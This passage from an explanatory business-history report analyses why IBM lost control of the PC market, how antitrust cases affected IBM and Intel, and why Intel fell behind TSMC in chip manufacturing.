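| Organizational experiment | Managers discover conflicts that they had not expected | The PCjr and the faulty disks embarrassed IBM, and salespeople competed with shops |
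| Assess and resolve | The firm changes its assets, or who controls them | IBM ended the unit's independence in 1985 and fitted the PC to the needs of its mainframe business |

An incumbent can act sensibly at every stage and still do badly in a new market, because it learns about the conflict between its old and new businesses only after it has invested. In 1981 the PC benefited greatly from sharing IBM's reputation. Office managers who knew nothing about PCs trusted the IBM name, and software companies wrote programs for the machine because they expected it to sell. The PC did not yet replace mainframes or work closely with them, so the PC and mainframe divisions had little to argue about.

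Once the PC business had grown, IBM's mainframe and PC customers wanted different things from it. Both wanted good quality, but mainframe buyers accepted proprietary systems and wanted long consultation before IBM changed anything. PC buyers wanted the latest parts quickly, at a low price, and compatible with everyone else's products. A company that releases products this quickly will sometimes release a bad one, as IBM did with the PCjr, and a bank about to spend millions of dollars on a mainframe could read about it and wonder whether IBM had become careless. Software companies had reason to doubt IBM's promises of openness, because most of its profit came from closed systems.

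Creating a firm within a firm therefore did not solve the problem. Cary could give Estridge's group its own staff, suppliers, shops and deadlines, but the group shared IBM's reputation as long as its computers carried the IBM name. Its freedom made it effective, but also let it affect how mainframe customers saw IBM.

Bonuses could not solve the problem either. Suppose that releasing a new PC early would earn the PC division $50 million but cost the mainframe division $80 million in lost trust. If IBM pays managers based on their own division's profit, the PC managers will support the release, although IBM as a whole would lose $30 million. If the release cost the mainframe division only $10 million, its managers would still oppose it, although IBM would gain $40 million. Senior managers could decide each case correctly if they knew the real figures, but both divisions have reasons to exaggerate.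 Bresnahan and colleagues concluded that only selling or separating the new business removes the conflict completely.

The history fits this model well, though parts of the evidence are weak. IBM's top committee left few written records, so the account depends on journalists, interviews and the recollections of Lowe, who had helped make the decisions. It shows that mainframe managers believed the PC was damaging IBM's reputation, but not how many mainframe orders IBM lost as a result. Mainframe sales were booming in the mid-1980s, when the damage should have appeared. The quarrel over commissions fits the model less well than the one over reputation, because IBM did not have to sell PCs through both its own salespeople and shops.

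It is even harder to know what an independent PC division would have achieved. It might have sold the first 80386 machine and avoided the PS/2, but it probably could not have stopped the clones. Compaq had legally copied the BIOS before the reorganization, and price competition from clones would have hurt an independent division too. Bresnahan and colleagues thought the reorganization made IBM's loss of technical leadership inevitable, but Bresnahan had observed in 2004 that a whole market of competing manufacturers, not a single one, took IBM's place.

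### Was IBM slow, afraid or careless?

IBM's slowness, a common explanation for the loss, helps to explain its later failures, but it was a result of the reorganization. IBM built the original PC in about a year, although observers thought its usual methods would have required two or three years of decisions. It also entered the market at a good moment, because Apple's new business computer, the Apple III, kept failing in use and Digital Research was slow to finish its improved CP/M. IBM became slow again after 1985, when the reorganized PC division had to seek agreement from the rest of the company.

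In 1980, nobody expected PCs to replace mainframes soon, and IBM chose to enter the market when its existing business faced no immediate threat. The mainframe managers who influenced the PS/2 saw the PC mainly as a useful addition to large systems. This weakens another common explanation, that IBM lost control because it feared PCs would take sales from its larger computers.

Some evidence points the other way. Langlois wrote in 1995 that the PC group rejected Intel's more powerful 8086 processor partly to avoid competing with other IBM divisions. His source was *Blue Magic*, a 1988 book about the project, and *The IBM PC, Part 1* warns that the book contains many mistakes. That history's simpler explanation is that IBM chose the 8088 because it worked with cheaper and more common supporting chips. Both reasons may have mattered, but the slightly slower processor did not stop the PC from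 becoming the standard.

Langlois argued in 1995 against the most popular explanation, which is that IBM could have dominated PCs as it dominated mainframes if it had written its own operating system and designed its own processor. His test case was DEC, which began developing a PC called the Professional at about the same time as IBM began developing its own. The Professional used DEC's own operating system, and DEC made almost every component itself, including the processor. It won design awards but sold badly, and DEC lost about $900 million on its desktop computers. The PS/2 is similar evidence, since IBM tried a more closed design there and buyers didn't want it.

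These cases suggest that IBM could not have built a successful closed PC in 1981, but they do not show that it had to give Microsoft such generous terms. IBM could have bought the operating system and still asked for exclusive rights, or at least a share of Microsoft's sales to other manufacturers. Langlois gave these terms more weight in the 2021 paper, arguing that a company can earn unusual profits from a system of standard parts only if it controls a bottleneck, a part with no good substitute. IBM limited Intel's power by making it license a second supplier for the processor. It took no similar precaution with Microsoft because it did not expect the PC to become important enough to need one.

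An exclusive licence to MS-DOS might not have protected IBM for long. Seattle Computer Products had copied CP/M, Compaq had copied the BIOS, and someone could have copied MS-DOS. Exclusive rights would have delayed the clones and denied Microsoft its easiest source of growth. But Gates insisted on being free to sell to others, and IBM had little time to find another supplier. Bresnahan described the choice of an open design as a trade of present benefits for uncertain future costs. The design got IBM into the market quickly, but it later allowed competitors to sell compatible machines.

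### Mistaken ideas or bad incentives?

Langlois offered a different explanation of why IBM changed course. He described a company's routines as categories into which managers sort whatever they meet. IBM's managers had learned from the success of the System/360 mainframes to look for proprietary designs, compatibility with IBM's own products and components from its own factories. IBM developed the PC differently only because Cary let a group work outside these routines. Even then, Langlois wrote, senior managers thought of it as a "marginal product to fill out our line." When the PC returned to IBM's normal structure, managers applied the old categories again. They made the PS/2 proprietary and used an older processor in its basic version because they thought of anything faster as a minicomputer.

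This account and the one based on shared reputation predict many of the same events, but they differ over what IBM's managers understood. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that IBM knew how to run an open PC business, having done so very successfully for more than two years. In their view, it stopped because the PC and mainframe businesses came into conflict. Langlois could reply that only the people in Boca Raton had this knowledge, and that a company has not learned something if most of its divisions cannot act on it. The decision to withdraw the PC/AT supports Langlois. IBM did not have to stop selling a successful PC to protect the reputation of its mainframes, but managers used to controlling when customers upgraded might well have thought it normal to do so. Conflict between the businesses better explains the quarrels of 1984, since both sides understood what they stood to lose.

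In *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"* (2012), the economist Giovanni Dosi accepted the history and agreed that running both businesses created extra costs. But he thought these costs resulted from something more basic, the abilities, shared ideas and internal politics that IBM had developed over decades. He particularly disliked the suggestion that IBM's final choice was a rational response to its incentives, and compared it to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that every disaster must have been for the best.

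Bresnahan and colleagues were more cautious than this comparison implies. They wrote that nobody knows whether IBM's leaders reorganized the PC division after a careful calculation, a wasteful political fight, or both. Their model depends only on the conflict between the two businesses, and Dosi agreed that their analysis holds whether or not IBM chose well.

Dosi thought IBM probably could have become a kind of "IBM Holding", which would own both businesses but let each follow its own strategy. He admitted that this would have gone against almost everything IBM believed about itself. If the PC company had kept the IBM name, mainframe customers could still have blamed IBM for another failure like the PCjr. Without the name, the PC company would have lost the main reason offices had bought its computers in 1981, although by 1985 it might have been well enough known to do without it.

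## How much did antitrust enforcement weaken IBM and Intel?

Antitrust law limits how a company with market power may compete. It can weaken a leader through a court order, or because the company changes its behaviour to avoid one. When IBM signed its contract with Microsoft in 1980, the US government was in the twelfth year of a lawsuit to break IBM up. Some historians and lawyers think fear of that lawsuit explains the generous terms IBM gave Microsoft better than carelessness does. Intel later faced cases over payments that discouraged computer makers from using AMD's processors.

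### What the government required of IBM

The government first sued IBM in 1932 for making customers of its tabulating machines, which sorted and counted data on punched cards, buy their cards from IBM too. The government won in the Supreme Court in 1936, but Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, found little sign that the victory changed the market. IBM had 88% of the market at the time of the suit and about 90% when the government sued again in 1952. More competition in cards did not make it easier to build a rival machine.

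The 1952 suit ended on 25 January 1956 in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. IBM also had to license its patents and supply parts and maintenance manuals to owners, so that other firms could do repairs. In 1963 IBM agreed to give up some of its capacity to make punched cards.

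Wiener, a trade journalist, observed that IBM still became the world's largest computer company while the decree was in force. Picker thought that antitrust policy may even have helped it. One day before IBM's settlement, the telephone company AT&T settled a separate case by agreeing to stay out of computing. AT&T's laboratories had invented the transistor, so the government had removed one of the few companies whose engineers might have matched IBM's. A timetable in the Federal Register (1996) scheduled the last provisions of IBM's decree to expire in July 2001.

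The Justice Department began a new investigation in January 1967 and sued on 17 January 1969. It accused IBM of monopolizing general-purpose computers by charging a single price for hardware, software and services, selling certain machines at a loss to frighten off competitors, and announcing products it could not deliver on time. It asked the court to split IBM into several companies. The trial opened in 1975 and lasted six years. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, dropped the case as "without merit". According to the legal commentary *AT&T and IBM*, Baxter thought the evidence "flimsy" and also worried about the cost, which he put at $1 million to $2 million a year. IBM paid no penalty and accepted no restrictions.

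### Who was responsible for unbundling?

The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* that the 1969 case succeeded even though the government never won it. In his view, managers who expect a court to examine their decisions compete less aggressively, and this gave other companies room to grow. The best evidence is IBM's decision to sell software separately, known as unbundling.

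In the 1960s, customers who leased an IBM mainframe also received programs and help from IBM's programmers at no extra charge, so independent software companies had to compete with programs that seemed free. On 23 June 1969, IBM offered 17 programs for separate lease and cut its hardware prices by 3%. The price cut was too small to leave customers much money to spend elsewhere, but leasing programs separately established them as products with their own prices.

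IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, had told the company that it would lose if it had to defend the single price in court. Thomas Watson Jr., then chief executive, wrote in his memoirs that he decided in late 1968 to unbundle, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. Burton Grad, who worked on software at IBM, gave a similar account.

Sceptics argue that IBM unbundled for commercial reasons. Three economists, including Franklin Fisher, who had been an expert witness for IBM, wrote in 1983 that IBM's main aim was to cut the cost of supporting customers. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, argued that IBM would probably have unbundled without a lawsuit, because computer companies are always combining products and separating them again.

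IBM said publicly in December 1968 that it was considering separate prices, a month before the government sued. The lawsuit itself therefore cannot have caused the change, but the investigation, then almost two years old, could have. Watson's account deserves more weight than Fisher's because Watson made the decision, and a chief executive looking back would normally prefer to take credit for foresight. Some people at IBM had already argued that software could be profitable but had not persuaded the company. Antitrust pressure probably explains why IBM unbundled in 1969. It is much less clear that software would have remained free for long without it, since the System/360 had already given software companies many compatible machines to write for.

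Unbundling did IBM little harm at first. Grad wrote that IBM became the largest supplier of software and services in the 1970s and 1980s, though it could never control that business as it controlled mainframe hardware. Packaged software was still a small industry in 1987, with US sales of $5.9 billion. Unbundling hurt IBM later and indirectly, because by the early 1990s customers who wanted to leave the mainframe could buy databases and business programs from companies that did not depend on IBM.

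### Did the lawsuit open up the PC?

Wu also thinks the lawsuit influenced the PC. By the late 1970s, lawyers took part in decisions at every level of IBM. Wu quotes the journalist Paul Carroll, whose book on IBM describes how lawyers decided what people could say in meetings. Executives could not discuss IBM's market share, and engineers could not buy a competitor's machine to study it. IBM gave all its employees a booklet on business conduct with the 1956 decree in the appendix. Frank Cary set up separate business units partly to prepare for a possible break-up, so the lawsuit may have helped create the group that built the PC.

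Wu accepts that IBM chose outside parts mainly to save time. But time does not explain why IBM let Microsoft sell the operating system to others, because an exclusive contract would have been just as quick to sign. Joseph Porac, a management scholar who studied the agreement, attributed its terms partly to IBM's bad experiences developing operating systems and partly to "antitrust phobia". The writers Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris thought IBM feared that software companies would sue if it owned the operating system.

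Stapp relied instead on a 1994 interview in which Bill Gates said that keeping the right to license MS-DOS to other manufacturers was "the key point of the negotiation". Microsoft accepted a low fixed fee from IBM because it expected to make its money from clones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had offered to sell IBM the system outright in 1980, so Gates may have made the deal sound more farsighted than it was. But IBM had also offered to buy CP/M, the rival operating system, which is hard to explain if its lawyers objected to owning an operating system.

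If the lawsuit had been holding IBM back, it should have become more aggressive after the case ended in January 1982, and in several ways it did. Stapp quotes the law professor Richard Epstein, who said that IBM lowered its prices to win back market share only when the case was over. In December 1982 IBM agreed to buy 12% of Intel, and it later raised its holding to about 20%. It also took legal action against companies that copied the PC's BIOS, and in 1987 it introduced the proprietary MicroChannel bus.

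This change supports Wu's claim that the case had restrained IBM, but weakens his claim that the restraint continued. Gates offered IBM 10% of Microsoft in 1986, and IBM refused. Bill Lowe, who then ran IBM's PC business, told Carroll that IBM did not want to seem to dominate the PC market too thoroughly. Yet IBM had already bought a much larger share of Intel, which made the PC's processor, so fear of the government can hardly be the whole explanation. IBM was also developing OS/2 with Microsoft and may not have seen a need to own part of the company.

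Epstein made the stronger claim that IBM deliberately raised prices during the case to reduce its share, which fell from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982. These figures must cover more than mainframes, where IBM's share was still much higher. Minicomputer sales were growing quickly, so IBM's share of all computers would have fallen whatever it charged. When the case was dismissed, *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* reported that analysts expected little effect on an industry where Japanese companies and makers of compatible equipment were already challenging IBM.

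The lawsuit probably made IBM more willing to accept Microsoft's terms, but IBM could have signed the same contract without it, given its need for speed, Microsoft's bargaining and its own low expectations for the PC. Antitrust enforcement also did not cause the fall in mainframe sales around 1991, which came nine years after the government dropped its case.

### Intel's rebates

In 2000, AMD complained about Intel to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and in 2005 it sued Intel in the United States. It objected mainly to rebates that computer makers received only if they bought all or nearly all their processors from Intel.

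A rebate of this kind can exclude a competitor even when the price looks reasonable. Suppose a manufacturer needs 100 processors and has to buy at least 70 from Intel, because its customers ask for them or AMD cannot make enough. Intel charges $100 each, or $90 each if the manufacturer buys all 100 from Intel, for a total of $9,000. If the manufacturer buys 30 from AMD instead, it pays Intel $7,000 for the other 70. To match the $9,000 total, AMD must sell its 30 for $2,000, or about $67 each, even though Intel's discounted price is $90. Lawyers use the as-efficient-competitor test to determine whether a rival with the same costs as Intel could match such an offer without losing money.

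In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion and ordered it to stop. The decision covered the rebates and what lawyers call "naked restrictions", which were payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or limit particular computers with AMD processors. The conduct took place between October 2002 and December 2007.

Intel settled with AMD that November. It paid $1.25 billion, renewed the two companies' patent licences for five years and agreed to stop making discounts conditional on exclusivity. In return, AMD dropped its lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Intel in December 2009 and settled in August 2010. The FTC's order imposed no fine, but prohibited Intel from rewarding computer makers for avoiding competitors' chips or punishing those that used them. It also required Intel to keep supporting the standard connection between its processors and other companies'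 graphics chips for at least six years.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected Intel's appeal in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the General Court found that the Commission had made errors in applying the as-efficient-competitor test and had not proved that the rebates could exclude AMD. *No clarity on exclusivity rebates*, by the law firm Noerr, explains that the court annulled the whole fine because it could not tell how much of it related to the naked restrictions. Intel got its money back, and the Commission lost its own appeal two years later, as the Court of Justice announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024).

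Meanwhile, the Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023 for the naked restrictions alone. *Microprocessors market* (2025), a press release from the EU courts, reported that the General Court had cut it to €237 million, partly because the payments affected relatively few computers. Intel told investors that it appealed again in February 2026. The appeal was published that April, more than 25 years after the first complaint (MLex, *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published*, 2026).

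### Did any of this affect what Intel later lost?

Intel's market share did not fall. In 2011, after the settlement and both orders, it still sold the great majority of PC and server processors. AMD had held about a quarter of the server market in 2006, when its chips were very competitive and some manufacturers were taking Intel's payments. By the time the authorities stopped the payments, Intel had better processors and no longer needed them. The settlement cost Intel the equivalent of about a tenth of its 2011 profit.

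The patent licence probably mattered more than the money. AMD needs a licence from Intel to use some of the technology in the x86 processors that both companies make, and the old licence limited how much of its x86 production AMD could outsource. AMD had just spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries, and Intel claimed that this broke the agreement. The 2009 settlement ended the dispute and let AMD use outside foundries freely. AMD later used them to make the processors that took sales from Intel. It might have won this freedom anyway, in court or when the licence next came up for renewal, but the settlement is the clearest link between the antitrust cases and a market that Intel lost.

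The FTC's protection for graphics chips was in effect when researchers began training AI systems on Nvidia's chips. Nobody can show that Intel would otherwise have blocked those chips, and doing so would have annoyed customers who wanted both companies' products. Antitrust authorities played no part in Intel's manufacturing problems.

### Before or after the market moved?

| Measure | When it took effect | State of the market by then |
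|---|---|---|
| IBM's consent decree | 1956 | Customers were about to move from tabulating machines to computers |
| IBM's unbundling | 1969 | Independent software companies were few and small |
| Break-up of IBM | Never; the government withdrew in 1982 | Minicomputers were well established and the PC was on sale |
| AMD settlement and FTC order | 2009-10 | AMD had lost its technical lead and separated its factories |
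| European fine | Still under appeal in 2026 | AMD had recovered and Nvidia led in data-centre chips |

Most of the formal remedies arrived late, partly because the courts were slow and partly because the markets changed during the litigation. According to Stapp, by the time IBM's trial began, more than half of the practices the government challenged involved products that had not existed in 1969. In 2025, European courts were still deciding how much Intel should pay for conduct that ended in 2007.

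The two measures that helped competitors most were IBM's separate pricing of software and Intel's freer patent licence. The companies decided on or agreed to these measures themselves, under legal pressure, and other firms could build on them for years. IBM made its change six years before its trial opened, when Microsoft did not yet exist.

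## Why did Intel lose the lead in chip manufacturing?

In the early 1980s, Intel's factories were worse than those of its Japanese competitors, and the company nearly failed as a result. It rebuilt them in the second half of that decade, led the world in making processors for more than twenty years, and fell behind the foundry Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) around 2018.

### The escape from memory chips

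Intel started in 1968 as a maker of memory chips and had almost the whole market for its first few years. Competitors caught up during the 1970s. Then Japanese manufacturers, including NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, began selling DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, at lower prices and with fewer faults. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, put Intel's share of the DRAM market at over 80% in the 1970s and 2% to 3% by 1984. Intel engineers who visited Japanese factories from late 1983 saw production lines where about 90% of the chips worked. Intel's average was about 50% in mid-1984, after a campaign that had doubled it.

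Andy Grove, then Intel's president, described what followed in his book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, which Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* quotes. Intel tried special-purpose memories and more advanced designs, hoping to charge twice the Japanese price, but the Japanese price kept falling. Profits from processors hid the losses until orders dried up in 1984. In mid-1985, Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board fired them both. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested they do it themselves.

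That took many more months. Managers called memories Intel's "technology drivers" because engineers perfected each new manufacturing process on memory chips, which were easy to test, before using it for processors. The sales staff thought customers would leave a supplier that didn't offer a full range of products. Grove even let the new head of the memory business finish developing a product that neither of them planned to sell. When Intel finally told its customers, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time.

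Grove described Intel's exit from memory chips as a story of leaders who were slow to face facts. Robert Burgelman, a management professor who wrote about it with Grove, paid more attention to people lower down in the company. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), Burgelman and Grove traced the earliest warnings to managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there had been laughing at them. By the time Grove and Moore made their decision, memory brought in only 4% of Intel's sales, according to the consulting firm Innosight. Factory managers had been giving scarce capacity to the most profitable chips, so production had moved towards processors before the company's strategy changed. But only Grove and Moore could reassign the development engineers, and the memory team had a new building in Oregon while the processor designers worked in a corner of an older factory.

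Leaving the memory business did not fix Intel's factories. Craig Barrett, who took charge of them in 1985, said in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, that academics had told Intel around 1984 to stop manufacturing and only design chips. Barrett closed eight plants, dismissed nearly 5,000 workers and copied Japanese methods of keeping production lines clean and machines running. Under a rule he introduced called "copy exactly", engineers developed each process in one pilot factory until its yield was high, and other factories then reproduced everything, down to the length of the pipes. Intel's yield rose from about 50% in 1985 to over 80% in 1992.

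A rising yen, which made Japanese chips more expensive, and a 1986 trade agreement that set a minimum price for them also helped Intel. Still, Intel lost $173 million that year, and its recovery depended on already having a second product that customers wanted.

### PC volume and tailored designs

The IBM PC and its clones used Intel's processors, which sold in huge numbers at high prices. Rumelt estimated that Intel kept 50% to 60% of its revenue after manufacturing costs in the 1990s and early 2000s, when most chipmakers kept 3% to 22%. These profits paid for new factories, which let Intel enter other markets. SiliconANGLE's *Inside Intel’s bid to rewire its destiny* (2025) describes how Intel used the scale it had gained from PCs to undercut the makers of expensive Unix servers and win over 90% of the data-centre processor market.

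The whole industry bought its machines from the same few suppliers and followed a common timetable for new process nodes, so money alone didn't explain Intel's lead. Rumelt thought Intel reached each new node about 18 months before its competitors because its chip designers and process engineers worked together. A foundry must publish design rules that suit hundreds of customers, but Intel wrote rules only for itself and could forbid any shape that was hard to print. It used its own software to design processors with plain, grid-like layouts, which gave good yields on new processes. Having designers and process engineers work together also let Intel introduce new materials and the three-dimensional transistor before anyone else.

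High volume also lowered costs through the learning curve. In its usual form, unit cost falls by a fixed share each time total past output doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(log₂(1 − r))

Here n is total output so far, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and r is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time total output doubles. If r is 20%, the exponent is log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32. A manufacturer with three times its competitor's total output then has unit costs about 30% lower, since 3^(−0.32) is about 0.70. If the competitor spends $50 on each working chip, the larger manufacturer spends about $35. With ten times the output, its costs are about 52% lower.

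The gap depends on the ratio between the two totals, so a smaller manufacturer cannot close it just by growing as fast as the larger one. The calculation is only an illustration, because the fall per doubling varies between products and each new process node makes some earlier experience obsolete. A firm that reaches a node first starts accumulating experience earlier, and a firm with more customers accumulates it faster. Until about 2010, Intel had both advantages in processors.

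### The phone business that Intel turned down

Intel acquired a promising phone chip design in 1998, long before the iPhone, through a legal settlement with DEC. It named the chip XScale. XScale used the Arm architecture, a set of basic instructions that the British company Arm licenses to other chip designers, instead of the x86 instructions in Intel's PC processors. Corcoran (2007) reported in Forbes that the business went badly. Phones had little suitable software, and the chips cost more to make than Intel had expected because it had to adapt processes tuned for PCs. Paul Otellini, who became Intel's president in 2002 and chief executive in 2005, said that phones "didn't play to any of our strengths." In 2006 Intel sold the phone-processor business to the chip company Marvell for $600 million.

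At about the same time, Apple asked Intel to make a processor for an unannounced product, and Otellini said no. He explained why in a 2013 interview with Alexis Madrigal for The Atlantic, available as MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel*. Apple had named a price and would not pay "a nickel more", but Intel forecast that the chip would cost more than that to make. Otellini thought no amount of volume would make up the difference. But "the forecasted cost was wrong and the volume was 100x what anyone thought," he said.

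These two mistakes were probably connected. A hundredfold increase in volume is about 6.6 doublings. If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling, it would drop to about 23% of its level at the smaller volume, so a forecast that underestimated sales a hundredfold could overstate the eventual unit cost more than four times. Intel's actual overestimate must have been smaller, because its factories already had experience with similar chips, but a chip that looked unprofitable at the forecast volume may have been profitable at the real one.

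Price may not have been the only reason Intel turned Apple down. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel* that Apple must have wanted an XScale chip, since no x86 processor would have fitted into a phone. XScale used the Arm architecture, which Intel had to license, and Intel saw itself as the designer of x86 and had little wish to build its future on Arm. XScale also had to compete for factory space with processors that earned far more per wafer. Favouring the most profitable chips had moved Intel out of its failing memory business in 1985, but twenty years later it kept the company out of the growing market for phone chips.

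Otellini had seen that computing was moving to cheaper devices. In 2005 he drew Intel's planners a chart that began with the $10,000 IBM PC and ended with a future market of a billion $100 devices a year, which would need chips that sold for about $10. He told Madrigal that the company had accepted this shift only around 2011. Intel's later phone processors, such as Medfield in 2012, still used x86 and lacked the built-in modem that Qualcomm, the leading maker of phone chips, included in its own. Intel stopped making phone processors in 2016.

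### How phones paid for TSMC's factories

TSMC began in 1987 as a foundry, making only chips that other companies designed. This let people start chip companies without spending billions on a factory, and by the 2000s most new chip firms had no factory of their own. TSMC made phone processors for Qualcomm and graphics chips for Nvidia on the same machines, so it learned from the combined output of competing companies, none of which needed to be as large as Intel.

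By 2013, Arm-based chips were in more than 95% of smartphones, and Arm's licensees shipped 2.6 billion chips in the first quarter of that year. That total exaggerates the pressure on Intel, because many of the chips sold for less than a dollar and came from old production lines. The expensive main processors in phones mattered more, because they needed small transistors that used little power. Phone makers also needed better processors every year, which gave foundries reliable customers for each new manufacturing process.

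Samsung made the first iPhone processors. When Samsung's own phones became serious competitors, Apple looked for another manufacturer, and Intel got a second chance. According to SiliconANGLE, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that Tim Cook told him privately in 2011, the year Cook became Apple's chief executive, that Intel did not know how to be a foundry. Apple chose TSMC, which began making iPhone processors in 2014.

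In *Is Intel Back?*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024) wrote that Intel's decline began when it lost the phone business. Phones gave Intel's competitors most of the growth in advanced chips, and with it the money and the manufacturing experience. In 2024 Apple alone was taking more than 45,000 wafers a month from TSMC's two newest processes. SemiAnalysis estimated that Meteor Lake, the only product then using Intel's newest process, had needed fewer than 20,000 wafers in its entire first year.

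TSMC also earned more than Intel from its old factories. It spreads the cost of a machine over five years in its accounts, but the machines last for decades, so an older production line costs little to run and brings in cash for the next one. TSMC could fill these lines with orders for car chips, power chips and other products that don't need the latest transistors. Intel used its lines mainly for its own processors, which soon moved to the next node, so it had no similar old, profitable capacity.

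### What went wrong at 10 nm

A process node's name no longer corresponds to a measurement on the chip. American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* explains that since about the 20 nm node each manufacturer has chosen its own numbers, and that Intel's 10 nm was comparable to TSMC's 7 nm. Comparing the two companies therefore means matching their nodes by density, the number of transistors in a given area.

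Intel wanted its 10 nm process to pack about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its 14 nm process, when a normal step was about twice. It planned to do this with the existing printing equipment. A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, and the closest spacing of lines that one exposure can produce is about

spacing = 2 × k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures the angle of light that the lens can collect, and k₁ describes how difficult the process is and cannot go below 0.25. The best machines of the time used 193 nm light and had an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 72 nm. In practice, chipmakers managed about 80 nm.

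To print finer lines, chipmakers divided one pattern into several steps, a method called multiple patterning. Two steps could bring the spacing down to about 40 nm, which TSMC used for the finest wires in its 7 nm process. Intel's target of 36 nm was slightly too fine for two steps, so it needed quadruple patterning. Each extra step can misplace a line or leave a speck of dirt. If 40 extra steps each spoil 1% of the chips, only about 67% survive (0.99⁴⁰).

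The alternative was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose 13.5 nm wavelength is short enough to print such wires in one exposure. Intel had supported this technology since 1997, when it joined a research group at a US government laboratory, and in 2012 it agreed to put about $1 billion into research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. But the machines were years late, and Intel's engineers decided not to wait for them. Rumelt wrote that nobody could predict when the machines would be ready.

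Intel's engineers made the job harder by changing several other things at once. They replaced some of the copper wiring with cobalt, which behaves better in very thin wires but was new to Intel's factories. They also moved the electrical contact for each transistor's gate, the part that switches the transistor on and off, from beside the gate to directly on top of it. This saved space but left little room for error. When chips failed, engineers had to work out which change was responsible, and some problems may have had more than one cause.

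Intel's expected and actual dates, taken mainly from its 2011 road map, Rumelt and SemiAnalysis, show how the lead disappeared.

| Intel's node | Intel's plan | Intel's volume production | TSMC's nearest node | TSMC's volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2013 | 2014 | 16 nm | 2015 |
| 10 nm | 2015, later 2016-17 | 2019-20 | 7 nm | 2018 |
| 7 nm, later renamed Intel 4 | 2021 | Late 2023 | 5 nm | 2020 |

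Patel, Doug and Xie (2024) calculated in *Intel on the Brink of Death*, another SemiAnalysis article, that TSMC had sold more than half a million 7 nm wafers by the time Intel shipped 10 nm products in volume. SemiAnalysis, using Intel's own assessment, wrote that Intel's lead of about three years had become a two-year lag by 2020. Rumelt estimated the earlier lead at 18 months, but he and SemiAnalysis agree that Intel fell behind and give the same years for the change.

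The close fit between Intel's designs and its factories made the delay worse. Intel had designed its next processors for the small transistors of the 10 nm process, and they would have been too large and power-hungry on the older 14 nm process. Engineers could not send the plans to another company as they were, because the layouts relied on Intel's proprietary rules and software. For several years Intel improved its 14 nm process and sold updated versions of an old design. In 2021 it adapted a newer design to 14 nm for desktop computers, but the best model had eight cores, two fewer than the one it replaced. By then AMD, which no longer owned factories, was selling processors that TSMC made at 7 nm.

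Intel used EUV for its next node, but that node was late too. Rumelt attributed much of this second delay to faulty masks, and thought Intel's habit of using its own design rules and tools had contributed. EUV required close work with ASML and with the software companies that served the rest of the industry, and Intel had less experience than TSMC in working with other companies this way.

### Volume, gamble or management?

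Intel's density target and the number of changes it made at once explain the failure of its 10 nm process better than its decision not to use EUV lithography. Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Intel Honesty* that Intel got stuck partly because it was reluctant to adopt expensive EUV machines. That can't be the main reason for the 10 nm failure, because TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use EUV either. TSMC also relied on multiple patterning, but with a slightly easier target, and it added EUV to a few steps in 2019, when the basic process already worked. Analysts in SiliconANGLE (2024) also credited TSMC's success to steady development without aggressive jumps.

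A shortage of money doesn't explain why Intel fell behind. In 2018 its revenue was about twice TSMC's, and it had spent $19.5 billion on research and $20 billion on factories in 2011 and 2012, when the 10 nm process was in development. These figures also weaken the argument that Intel fell behind because it missed out on the volume from phone chips, and so does the timing. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, but Intel was still first to 14 nm seven years later. If phones alone had been decisive, Intel should have fallen behind gradually, probably by no more than a year at first. Instead, it lost several years on a single node.

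Lost volume is a more convincing explanation for what came afterwards. A manufacturer can recover from one bad process if it has enough customers to pay for the next, as Intel had in the 1980s. By 2020 TSMC had Apple's orders for 5 nm, which Intel could not match, and was improving that process as it made chips for sale. Intel could produce good test results but had few products to learn from.

SemiAnalysis blamed Intel's managers and directors above all. In its account, Otellini, the first chief executive who was not an engineer, replaced a culture of open technical argument with internal politics. His successor, Brian Krzanich, let the 10 nm problems continue for years. Bob Swan, a finance specialist who led the company from 2018 to early 2021, spent more than $36 billion buying back Intel's shares, compared with $38 billion on factories and equipment. Seven of the eleven directors who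 dismissed Swan's successor, Pat Gelsinger, in 2024 had no relevant experience of the chip industry.

Rumelt called the idea that buybacks ruined Intel "basically wrongheaded", and the dates of the 10 nm failure support his view. Swan took over when that process was already about three years late, and higher payouts to shareholders in 2019 cannot have affected a density target that engineers had chosen several years earlier. Krzanich is also a counterexample to the claim that Intel suffered from a lack of engineers at the top, since he started in its factories and spent his whole career at the company.

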